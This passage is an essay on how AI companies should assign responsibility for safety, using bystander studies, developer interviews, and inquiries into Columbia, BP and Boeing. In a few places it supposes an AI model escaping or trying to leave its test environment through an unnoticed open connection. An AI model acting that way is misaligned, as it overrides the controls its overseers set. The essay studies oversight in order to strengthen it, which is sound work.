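This is closer to the situation at an AI company than a seizure or a street fight. It also suggests that staff may not report a danger everyone has noticed, even if they believe that they won't be punished and that managers will listen. Someone who finds the open connection may keep quiet because they assume the other seven teams have seen it, even if they aren't afraid to speak up.

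The researchers expected the effect to be strongest where a person's colleagues got on well with their managers, because it is then easy to believe that a colleague will pass the message on. They report evidence for this. A friendly workplace could make each employee less likely to speak up about a known problem. Managers there may also assume that silence means nothing is wrong, because they expect their staff to tell them about problems.

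But the employees who keep quiet could be right. If 20 people know about a fault and one reports it, 19 more reports would only waste the manager's time. The findings are about how willing each person is to speak, so they don't show how often a manager hears nothing. Here too, the chance that each person speaks can fall while the chance that someone speaks rises. If one person who knows about a danger would report it 60% of the time, and each of eight would report it only 20% of the time, the manager is still more likely to hear about it from the eight, with a chance of about 83%. The group is less likely to get the message through only if each of the eight would speak up less than about 11% of the time, or if they all keep quiet for a shared reason, such as a rumour that the manager already knows.

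The survey at the electronics company also shows only a correlation. Problems that everybody knows about may differ from problems that only one person has found. They may be old, or managers may have already decided to tolerate them, which would give staff a different reason to say nothing. The two experiments handle this better because the researchers varied who knew about the problem while keeping the problem the same, but students and survey participants had much less to lose than employees do.

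### Strangers and colleagues

Engineers differ from the students on the intercom in ways that could make them more or less likely to act.

People at work have roles. Darley and Latané deliberately removed the one person who was obviously responsible, so their experiment resembles a company that has assigned the log to nobody. It is weaker evidence about a company with a working safety team. The premedical student in the experiment was not on duty and had no more responsibility for the victim than anyone else. A closer test of the defenders' argument would add a listener whose job was to help the victim and count how many of the others still left their rooms. Interviews with software developers are more direct evidence of how people behave alongside specialists.

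Colleagues can also talk to each other. Darley and Latané thought that the walls between the Genovese witnesses had prevented communication that might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility. An engineer who is unsure about an address can quickly ask the security team whether they approved it. At least two people then know that the question is open, and each knows that the other knows. A warning in a channel that all eight teams read works less well, because every reader can suppose that someone else will answer, much as the students did. If no one replies, the silence may persuade her that the traffic is harmless.

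People at work may put their careers at risk by acting, whereas the students worried about making fools of themselves in front of a stranger. An engineer who asks for a test to be halted may delay colleagues she will work with for years, and her manager may remember it if the alarm was false. In the volunteer's dilemma, if the burden of acting is half of what each team stands to gain, the chance that none of the eight acts rises from 7.2% to about 45%. If the burden is only a hundredth of the gain, the chance falls to about 0.5%. So a company that cannot decide who should watch for a danger can still help a lot by making it easier and safer to report one. Some employees of AI companies have spoken up at considerable personal sacrifice, but the model only describes how people can be expected to act on average.

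In all of these studies, people also knew already that something needed to be done. The students heard the seizure, the bystanders saw the fight, the online workers received a request, and the employees knew about the problem. Someone reading a log doesn't yet know whether there is a problem, and has to keep looking when there is usually nothing to find. None of these researchers observed colleagues sharing such a dull task for months. People may become less careful over that time even if nobody else could do the task, so a company could mistake boredom for diffusion of responsibility and add or remove checkers when it should have automated the check.

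Finally, the bystanders in the videos and the students on the intercom had some sympathy for a victim they could see or hear. When a model escapes from a test, most of the harm may fall on another company or on the public, whom the eight teams never meet. Each team may then see too little benefit in reading the log to justify the hour it takes. In that case the volunteer's dilemma no longer applies, and reducing the number of teams from eight to one would not help unless the company also gave the remaining team a reason to do the work.

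## Does a specialist team make other engineers less careful?

The defenders' reply depends on engineers becoming much less careful when specialists are around. In the earlier example, where a weak safety team left the company worse off, the size of this effect on the other eight teams was an assumption. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare similar engineers with and without specialists behind them. Studies of software security come fairly close, because many ordinary developers work alongside security specialists. A security hole is also like an open connection, because everything seems to work until somebody exploits it.

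### Developers who trusted someone else to check

*Interactive Programming Support for Secure Software Development* (Xie, 2012), a doctoral dissertation at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, describes interviews with 15 professional developers. Xie had published the study a year earlier with Heather Lipford and Bill Chu. Twelve of the developers were former students of the university, and on average they had worked in software for more than 12 years. Seven could name code patterns that create security holes and explain how to fix them, and another five had moderate knowledge of the subject.

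But when Xie asked what they did about security themselves, they kept pointing to other people. One thought the designers should consider every possible attack, and that his own job was just to turn their design into code. Some relied on colleagues who reviewed the code before the company used it, and others relied on testers. One said every group at his company had a dedicated security team. Xie writes that developers showed "a relaxed attitude" when they knew experts would back them up.

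This is very close to what the defenders claim, but the security team was only one of many things these developers trusted. One relied on his employer's software vendors to patch any holes that were found. A developer of middleware, the software that connects other programs, thought the group building the public website had more to worry about. Two others believed their users were too few and too well known to be a threat. Even without a security team, these developers would still have had plenty of reasons not to worry.

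The developers trusted people at both earlier and later stages. A developer can assume the designer has thought of an attack while the designer assumes a tester will catch it. Some critics in banking make a similar complaint about the three lines model.

Deadlines also affected how careful developers were. One developer said that the only way to fit a three-month project into three weeks was to cut corners, including on security. He might have done so with or without a security team.

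Xie did not interview a comparison group of developers without specialists to rely on, or measure whether those who relied on specialists wrote worse code. The dissertation recommends a tool that highlights risky code while the developer types, as a word processor underlines spelling mistakes. The company's software security group would set the tool's rules, so this remedy for developers' reliance on others would still need specialists.

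### Teams with strong testers also wrote more careful code

The teams in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018) varied more. Assal and Chiasson interviewed 13 developers in North America, two of whom also described a previous job, so the study covered 15 teams at 15 companies. They rated how seriously each team took security at six stages, from designing the software to testing the finished product. Six teams considered security at most stages, while the other nine barely considered it or ignored it.

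The nine inattentive teams commonly made one person or team solely responsible for security. At one small company, the engineer who looked after the computers also tested for security, "whenever he decides". A developer there had recently taken an online course in web security but did not use it to check his own code. He said he could "get away with" security bugs but would have to answer for a fault in a feature.

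So far this supports the defenders, but the attentive teams had specialists too. They relied on an independent team to test the finished product, and in one company developers had to give a reason for dismissing the testers' objections. Where the company promoted security, developers also spoke of it as a shared responsibility. These teams had roughly what the third view recommends.

Assal and Chiasson's ratings also allow a rough comparison that they did not make. The table divides the teams by whether anyone actively tested the finished product for security. It leaves out one team whose developer did not discuss that stage.

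| Did anyone actively test the finished product for security? | Teams | Developers actively considered security while writing code | Developers tested their own code for security, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Inconsistently or not at all | 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Developers thought about security as they wrote code on seven of the eight teams with strong testing at the end (top row), compared with one of the other six teams. If strong testing made developers careless, we would expect the top row to have the lower figures.

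The numbers are tiny, and each team's ratings come from a single developer, who may have rated a favourite employer highly on everything. A company that cares about security is also likely both to hire testers and to expect careful code, so the table does not show that the testers made anyone more careful. But it does make it hard to believe that specialists usually make other engineers much less careful.

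The last column gives the defenders a little more support. Few developers in either row tested their own code for security. One who worked with a separate test team said looking for vulnerabilities was "someone else's to do". The only team that made security a priority in developer testing belonged to the smallest company in the study. Its developer explained that a small company finds it very hard to catch all its bugs after release. People may do more when they expect less help later, although this company also had its finished product tested.

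Two other teams had no security testing at the end of development, because nobody at one company tested the finished product and the quality team at the other ignored security. Neither team's developers tested their own code for security, though they should have been among the most careful in the study if specialists made developers careless. One of them had asked her managers about security, and they told her the company was not focusing on it.

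### Whether the findings come back

Having specialists doesn't by itself determine how careful other engineers will be. The examples of three of the teams suggest that it may matter more whether the specialists' findings reach the people who made the mistakes.

On one team, a newly hired tester tried to break the product and found a serious security flaw. The developers had not been thinking about security, but afterwards they started checking, for example, that users could not see another account's information by editing a web address. This is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after comparison, and here the arrival of someone who looked for security problems made the developers more careful.

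On another team, the company expected the final security test to find nothing. If the testers did find a hole, the developer who had left it would "be in trouble" and would have to fix it as soon as possible. A developer on a third team knew that testers checked security but couldn't remember them ever reporting a vulnerability to her. She considered security testing outside her job.

The same difference could arise with the unread log. Suppose the ninth team finds the connection that the infrastructure engineers left open on Thursday. If the safety staff quietly close it themselves, the engineers learn that nothing happens when they skip their check. If the safety staff instead tell the engineers and their manager, and the manager asks why the checks stopped, the engineers have a reason to start again. Three developers' accounts are too few to establish this, but a company could act on the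 idea with little effort and without closing its safety team.

Moving a specialist onto a team may mean that she hears about problems sooner, but it doesn't stop her colleagues from relying on her. In a fourth team, only one developer had a background in security, so he took the sensitive features and tested them. His colleagues did not test their own code for security, and nobody expected them to. His role was much like that of a "security champion", a developer whom software companies often appoint to look after security within an ordinary team. His colleagues left security to him just as developers elsewhere left it to a separate department.

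The arrangement can also wear out the specialist. On one of the attentive teams, the few people who knew about security became "overloaded" because they had to review other people's code on top of their usual work. An AI company that replaced its safety team with one knowledgeable engineer in each product group could expect the same complaint.

### What developers say about responsibility

In *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States, who had an average of 16 years' experience. They gave the developers 29 possible reasons for neglecting security and asked how much they agreed with each.

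The developers Assal and Chiasson asked generally rejected the suggested reasons for neglecting security. The most common obstacle was that their company had no formal process for it, followed by not knowing about tools that could analyse their code. "Someone else handles it" came tenth, and "it's not in my job description" came 17th. Among their strongest reasons for caring about security was the belief that everyone involved in development shares responsibility for it. Assal and Chiasson contrasted this with earlier studies, including the one by Xie, Lipford and Chu, in which developers tended to treat security as someone else's responsibility.

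Assal and Chiasson's survey did not record whether each company had a specialist team. Company size is a crude substitute, assuming larger companies are more likely to have one. They found no evidence that developers in companies with 500 or more employees devoted a smaller share of their effort to security than those in smaller companies. Nor did they report a difference by size in the group of reasons that includes "someone else handles it". Developers in smaller companies were more likely to blame competing priorities, the lack of a plan, or their own lack of knowledge and tools. These results give no sign that developers in large companies feel excused from security work, but a survey of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and some small companies have specialists while some large ones have weak specialist teams.

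People's opinions about their duty can differ from what they do, though. Xie's interviewees also thought security was important, but slides by Chu and Xie (2011) summarising the interviews describe a clear pattern of programmers who understood security well and did not consistently apply what they knew. In the survey, seven developers who had shipped vulnerable code said that, when a deadline was close, they would release a product with a way to switch off the unsafe feature remotely and deal with the problem later. Developers may also be poor judges of why they hold back, as the students in the intercom experiment were.

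The survey is more useful on what makes people careful. Of the 43 developers whose software had suffered a security problem, 79% said it had made them more concerned about security in the long term, and 77% said the same of their teams' other developers. As in the story of the new tester, developers paid more attention after seeing a real problem in their own work. An AI company with a good safety record may have to create that experience deliberately, for instance by showing engineers the near misses that its safety staff find.

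### AI engineers pass responsibility to different people

Studies have found that people who build AI also pass responsibility to others, but often not to specialists. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study, AI developers said they wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with the people who used their systems. They thought of harm mostly as physical injury. One developer of healthcare AI, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

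*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises other interviews by Widder and Nafus (2023), who described AI as a chain of components and services that different people build. The engineers they interviewed took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, so they could ignore harm that arose elsewhere in the chain.

The engineers on the eight teams could reason the same way without a safety team, so closing a specialist team would not stop them. Closing it could make things worse if the specialists were the people who looked at how the parts fitted together.

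Sometimes the specialists have too little influence for anyone to rely on them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises Ali's 2023 study of ethics teams at technology companies. The teams had few resources and little support from senior managers. Product teams often consulted them shortly before a launch, and the ethics teams had no authority to insist on important changes. Their staff had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and succeeded with some teams but not others.

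This supports the defenders' complaint that separate teams arrive late and lack power. It doesn't show whether the product teams would have thought harder about ethics without the specialists. Since some product teams resisted the specialists' advice, their neglect may have had more to do with what their managers rewarded than with any belief that the ethics team was taking care of the ethics.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) also gives managers' rewards as the main explanation. Researchers interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified dangers such as inaccurate answers and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but could not, because of deadlines, box-ticking compliance procedures and rewards that favoured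 speed. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The researchers plan to test the findings in a larger survey.

An engineer who notices a problem and does nothing may have relaxed because a safety team exists, or may have given up because she learned that complaining harms her career. The two look much alike from the outside but need different remedies. Closing the safety team might make the relaxed engineer more careful, but the one who has given up would still keep quiet, and would have one fewer place to take her concern. A chief executive who hears that his engineers leave safety to the safety team should therefore find out what happened to the last engineer who spoke up.

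### Measuring the effect

The evidence suggests that some engineers relax when they expect a specialist to check their work, while others stay careful or become more so. It doesn't show how common either response is or how much it affects the number of mistakes. Researchers found the relaxed attitude through interviews, which are a good way to learn how engineers explain their own conduct. Comparing companies with and without specialists can mislead, because companies don't hire them at random. A company may hire specialists because it cares about security, or because its developers know too little to do the work themselves. In the first case the specialists will seem to make their colleagues careful, and in the second careless, even if they have no effect.

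An AI company could measure the effect on its own staff. Before and after changing its safety team, it could leave harmless mistakes, such as a connection to a dummy server it controls, in some of its test environments and count how many the other engineers report before the safety staff do. It would have to choose the environments at random and keep the exercise secret from the engineers. If the other engineers reported far fewer mistakes when the company had a safety team, that would support the view that the team makes them less careful, at least at that company. The safety team might still catch more mistakes than the other engineers missed.

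## What accident inquiries found about who was responsible for safety

After a serious accident, investigators can read emails and interview the people involved to find out who noticed the danger and what happened to their warnings. Three well-documented cases are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, BP's accidents at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico, and Boeing's problems with the 737 MAX. In each case, the questions are who had a duty to act, who owned the task, who could stop the work, and who answered for the result.

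### Columbia's missing photographs

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the engineers' attempts to find out during the flight how bad the damage was.

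On the second day of the flight, engineers reviewing launch film saw the foam strike. It was larger than any they had seen before, and no camera showed the damage clearly. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager for help getting photographs of Columbia in orbit, which the military could take. Another group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, began calculating what the foam might have done. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager passed on a second request for pictures, made by employees on that team. The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a third to his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

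Two managers who had heard about these requests phoned contacts at the Defense Department, which started working out how to take the pictures. One of them then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight. She asked four senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

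Rocha's team took this as a refusal of its own request, although it was partly a response to the one Page had started. A contractor's manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory". When investigators later asked the team's members what "mandatory" meant, most shrugged. Managers wanted proof that the damage was dangerous before they would ask for the photographs that the engineers needed to prove it.

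Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and quoting the NASA posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own department. He declined because he thought the same managers would have to approve it.

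Everyone at NASA had the duty described on the posters. Rocha's team had the task of estimating the damage, but the investigators found that no mission manager "appeared to 'own' the Team's actions", so nobody senior was responsible for getting the team what it needed. Ham had the authority to order or cancel the pictures, and she cancelled them without finding out who wanted them. In July 2003 she said she had never received a formal request for them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). That is consistent with the investigators' account, in which the requests went by phone and through the engineering department instead of up the mission's chain of command.

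After the accident, managers said that any engineer with a safety concern had been obliged to tell them. The investigators replied that managers had a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation to make it possible for engineers to reach them. One danger of relying on a general duty to speak up is that managers can cite it afterwards to blame their staff, even when, as here, the staff had asked for help three times.

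The photographs might have mattered, because the investigators concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. Managers had assumed that nothing could be done about serious damage.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

NASA also had a separate safety organisation, whose representatives attended meetings at every level but said little. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, discussed the photographs with a safety official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official. The Houston official had heard that the strike was "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience. O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers.

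Before the Columbia accident, the safety department did nothing while the engineers closest to the problem tried to act, which defenders of embedded safety work could cite in support of their approach. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the safety staff's silence on their lack of independence and resources. Much of their money came from the shuttle programme, which they were checking and which decided how much safety support to "buy". One division chief in Houston represented the space center, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one.

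At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, NASA had moved safety staff into the department that prepared shuttles for launch. The investigators thought this made the staff even more dependent on the programme, and worried that quality inspectors would become too familiar with the people they were supposed to check. Dependence on the programme was also a problem for safety staff in their own division.

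NASA had received repeated warnings about its safety organisation before the Columbia accident. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created one at headquarters but made it responsible for policy and advice, while the programmes kept paying for much of the safety work. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. In 2002 another review found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. Yet NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators found that this was not true in practice.

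No person or office in the programme was responsible for combining the risks of the shuttle's separate parts into one overall assessment. Responsibility for the shedding foam shifted between the office in charge of the fuel tank and the office in charge of the orbiter, which carried the crew. The NASA inquiry therefore supports the critics' complaint that many teams each see only part of a danger. But NASA's safety division didn't combine the risks either, so having such a division is not enough.

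### How the Navy separated safety from schedule

The investigators compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors on ships and submarines, and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, certifies that submarines can keep the sea out and recover if they flood.

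In both programmes, the manager who has to build or run the vessel on time and within budget cannot relax a safety requirement alone. Under SUBSAFE, a technical authority sets the requirements and must approve any exception, and a separate organisation checks that the shipbuilders have met the requirements. A presentation by Eccles describes this as a "balanced separation of authorities" among the programme manager, the technical authority and the safety and quality authority.

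The technical authority is made up of engineers. In 2003 it belonged to the Navy's deputy commander for ship design, Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). At Naval Reactors, the technical authority is responsible for safety and does not leave it to a separate safety department. The Navy's approach partly satisfies both the defenders, because the engineers who understand the design are responsible for making it safe, and the critics, because those engineers don't have to answer for the schedule.

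The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this system, the manager who wanted to keep the mission on schedule would not also have decided whether the foam strike was "in-family". The recommendation goes further than the nuclear industry's doctrine, which lets safety staff advise line managers but not overrule them.

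The Navy also tries to preserve independent judgment. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, and when nobody dissents, managers have to examine the question critically themselves. In the Mission Management Team's meetings about Columbia, by contrast, members felt pressure to keep quiet about anything outside their own speciality. Rocha's team presented its damage estimate to lower-level managers in a 40-minute briefing, and the Mission Management Team then heard a three-minute summary.

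### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, when a distillation tower overfilled. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180 others. Many of them were in or near work trailers close to the stack, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*.

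The operators were responsible for filling the tower and could have stopped, but they didn't know it was overfull. An instrument gave a misleading reading of the liquid level, and the supervisor on duty had left because of a family emergency, with nobody of similar experience to replace him.

Other people at BP had known for years that the refinery was dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes earlier occasions when the tower had overfilled, missed chances to replace the kind of vent stack that failed, and a 2002 study that warned of a major accident. One of the key risks listed for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". The refinery's managers had therefore heard the warnings, but only executives could approve much of the spending needed to act on them. Claims Journal (2007) quotes the safety board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, as saying that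 BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about such risks. The first failure calls for a better reporting line, and the second for someone with the power to make executives respond.

A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had reduced personal injuries, such as those from falls, and mistook this for evidence that it was also preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which engineers call process safety, CBS News reported. A worker can do a lot to avoid falls by being careful, but he cannot replace a vent stack or decide where the company puts its trailers. Telling everyone to work safely is therefore a better way to prevent falls than explosions.

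The refinery had belonged to Amoco, which merged with BP in 1998. After the merger, BP broke up Amoco's central safety organisation and gave many of its functions to the business units. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this saved money but weakened process safety, whose staff no longer reported to the refinery's top leaders. Of the three cases, this is the closest parallel to an AI company breaking up a safety team. But BP had also cut budgets, so it is unclear from the inquiry how much of the harm came from the reorganisation.

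The inquiries assigned responsibility differently. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels of the BP Corporation". Thompson would probably find this unsatisfying, since it comes close to blaming the organisation as a whole. The Baker panel, which BP set up at the safety board's urging and paid for, was more specific about who should be responsible in future. *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions* (Convenience Store News) reports that the panel recommended BP define what it expected of executives, managers and supervisors, and hold each of them accountable for process safety. The panel also wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's directors for five years.

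### After Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, during those five years, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The Baker panel had examined BP's American refineries, not its wells.

That September, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central safety and operational risk function, led by Mark Bly, who reported to him. BP placed the function's specialists inside its drilling projects, refineries and other operations, where they could find out what was going on, but they reported to Bly instead of the local manager. They audited the operations and could intervene in technical decisions. On paper, this was an attempt to make safety staff both involved and independent, the two of Woods's four requirements that are hardest to combine.

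Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on both BP disasters, uses this reorganisation to support the argument of *Organising for Safety* (2019) that structure creates culture. By culture he means how people in an organisation habitually behave, which he thinks depends largely on what their bosses reward. If an engineer's pay and promotion are decided by a local manager whose own bonus depends on production, the engineer will learn not to press an expensive objection. An engineer whose boss is a senior safety or engineering executive has less reason to keep quiet. Hopkins therefore expects a company to improve its safety culture by changing reporting lines and bonuses, and doubts that posters and training will do much alone. At NASA, for example, Rocha remembered what the posters said and still deferred to his managers.

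The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that NASA needed a new structure, but it also said that culture can "persist through reorganizations". NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger and then repeated many of the same mistakes. Hopkins's defenders can answer that this reorganisation was weak because the programmes still controlled much of the money.

Sidney Dekker, another writer on accidents, argues in *The Safety Anarchist* (2017) that safety bureaucracies multiply rules and paperwork and undervalue the judgement of the people doing the work. Even an independent central safety function can know too little about that work, or spend its time checking forms.

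Reorganising can itself cause confusion. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP had separated the reporting lines of its drilling engineers from those of its operations staff, the kind of change Hopkins favours. Three days before the blowout, the manager in charge of the well's operations complained about this separation in an email to his boss and asked, "What is my authority?" The presidential commission that investigated the disaster published the email. An AI company that gives its safety staff a new boss would need to settle who has what authority before the next dangerous test.

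It is also unclear whether structure came before commitment to safety at BP. Dudley created the central safety function after a disaster that threatened the company's survival, when its leaders had strong reason to care about safety, and they might have made BP safer under many different structures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City to a 2022 fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. One fire does not prove that the central function failed, but it shows that serious accidents remained possible after BP created it.

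### Boeing employees and their safety roles

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture and on the system that lets certain Boeing employees approve designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, so they can come under pressure from the company whose aircraft they are checking.

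The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's written safety procedures followed the accepted international framework but did not ensure that all employees understood their own part in it. The procedures and training were complicated and constantly changing, which confused people, especially across different sites and groups of workers. Senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and some staff doubted that they could report problems openly without retaliation.

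Boeing had also reorganised the management of the employees who act for the regulator. The panel thought this reduced other managers' opportunities to interfere with them, but not enough, because retaliation was still possible through their salaries and layoff rankings. Both findings support Hopkins's point about who controls a specialist's career.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing required a record of the removal, but nobody made one, so later inspectors had no prompt to check the bolts and Boeing could not look up who had done the work. In 2025 the board attributed the accident mainly to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate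 training, guidance and oversight.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who was acting on the regulator's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. A company can therefore give a named person the authority to refuse approval and still pressure that person to grant it.

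### What each side can take from the inquiries

The strongest findings for critics of making safety every team's job are about independence. At BP, NASA and Boeing, people who cared about the schedule could influence those who were supposed to check the work. BP weakened its process safety staff by dispersing them, NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and Boeing's approvers were open to pressure from colleagues with deadlines.

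Rocha and his colleagues understood the danger much better than the safety staff did, and Naval Reactors expects the engineers responsible for technical requirements to be responsible for safety too. Defenders of making safety every team's job can cite both examples, but neither supports making engineers responsible for safety while they report to managers whose main concern is delivery. Rocha worked under a similar arrangement, and his request was not granted.

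For the third view, the most useful finding is that no manager was responsible for the Debris Assessment Team's work. Every engineer had a duty to speak up and several did, but someone with enough authority to act needed to be responsible for their warnings. The Boeing panel adds that employees need to have their safety role explained, because they can't carry out a role they don't understand. The three cases suggest that putting safety specialists in their own department matters less than letting someone other than the person responsible for the schedule make decisions about safety.

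### Inquiries study failures

These findings come from organisations that had serious accidents. If nine out of ten companies let their programmes pay the safety staff who check them, and this made no difference to accidents, about nine out of ten accident inquiries would still find safety staff who depended on the programme. Investigators might then conclude that this had caused the accidents. To test that, someone would have to find out how many companies without accidents do the same.

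A long run without a disaster doesn't show that an organisation has a good arrangement for safety. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, despite much the same weaknesses in its safety organisation. The Baker panel found that BP lacked effective process safety leadership at all five of its American refineries, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), but only Texas City had an accident on that scale. The Navy's record of 5,500 reactor-years is more impressive, but reactors on ships have different dangers from rockets launched into orbit.

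The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives one comparison that includes successes as well as failures. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with no stake in schedule or cost, independently checked rockets before the US Air Force launched them. These launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. We would expect a lower failure rate if independent checking worked, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on preparing them.

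Investigators also judge decisions knowing how they turned out. In early 2003 NASA was tracking more than 4,000 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for over 3,200 of them. Foam had hit shuttles many times without causing a disaster. A manager who took every such warning seriously might never have launched a shuttle. This makes the managers' mistake easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse cancelling the photographs without asking the engineers why they wanted them.

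### From shuttles to AI models

AI companies know less about their hazards than refineries or the Navy know about theirs. Engineers know what happens when a distillation tower overfills, and a submarine inspector can check a pipe joint against a written standard. Nobody can yet write an equally precise standard for what a powerful model may safely be able to do, so a technical authority at an AI company would have fewer settled requirements to enforce. It could start with ordinary engineering questions that an inspector can answer, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet and whether somebody has read the log.

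AI models also change every few months. NASA's managers took comfort from earlier foam strikes, although the one on Columbia was larger than any before it. An AI company could make the same mistake if an earlier model had tried to leave its test environment and done no harm. The next model may be much better at hacking, so the earlier case would be little evidence of what it would do. Because past experience becomes less useful with each new model, an independent authority would have to decide again each time what counts as abnormal.

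Frequent change also makes it harder to keep responsibilities clear. Boeing's constantly changing procedures confused its staff, even though it builds some aircraft types for decades. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years, while Scandinaro led preparedness at OpenAI for about five months. The investigations that followed the AI companies' own incidents in 2026 are more direct evidence about such companies, but they too were prompted by failures.

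Columbia's managers could not undo the launch, but an AI company can usually halt a test within minutes and lose only time and computing costs. It also runs far more tests than NASA flew missions. If it recorded every warning, halted test and false alarm, as well as the tests where nothing went wrong, it could learn without waiting for a disaster how often a given way of assigning responsibility for safety catches problems.

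## Does naming one responsible person solve the problem?

The third view depends on naming who is responsible for each safety task or decision. British regulators have required banks to do a version of this since 2016. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a named officer for its policy on catastrophic risks since before most of its rivals published such a policy. Psychologists have studied how people's judgement changes when they know they will have to explain themselves.

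### Britain's senior managers

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission asked why so few senior bankers had faced any consequences. It concluded in 2013 that they had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This was an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. By then, regulators had penalised only one person, the head of corporate lending, over the failure of the bank HBOS.

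Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. A bank must get a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that every large bank must assign to someone. Gaps in the map are therefore visible before anything goes wrong. The IAEA's advisers had a similar aim when they told nuclear managers to compare their job descriptions.

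Senior managers also have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent their firm from breaking rules. To penalise a manager under this duty, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in the part of the business the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do to prevent it. The original law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament changed this before it took effect.

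Suppose the same rules applied to the AI company with the unread log. The head of evaluations could not defend herself by saying that eight teams had access to the log, because her statement of responsibilities would make her responsible for the test. But if she could show that she had assigned the check, asked about it each week and found a replacement when the engineer fell ill, she would not have broken her duty, even if the connection went unnoticed. The regime punishes managers for neglecting their part of the business but does not require them to guarantee the result.

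The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. A large majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering the authority that approves their managers, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with.

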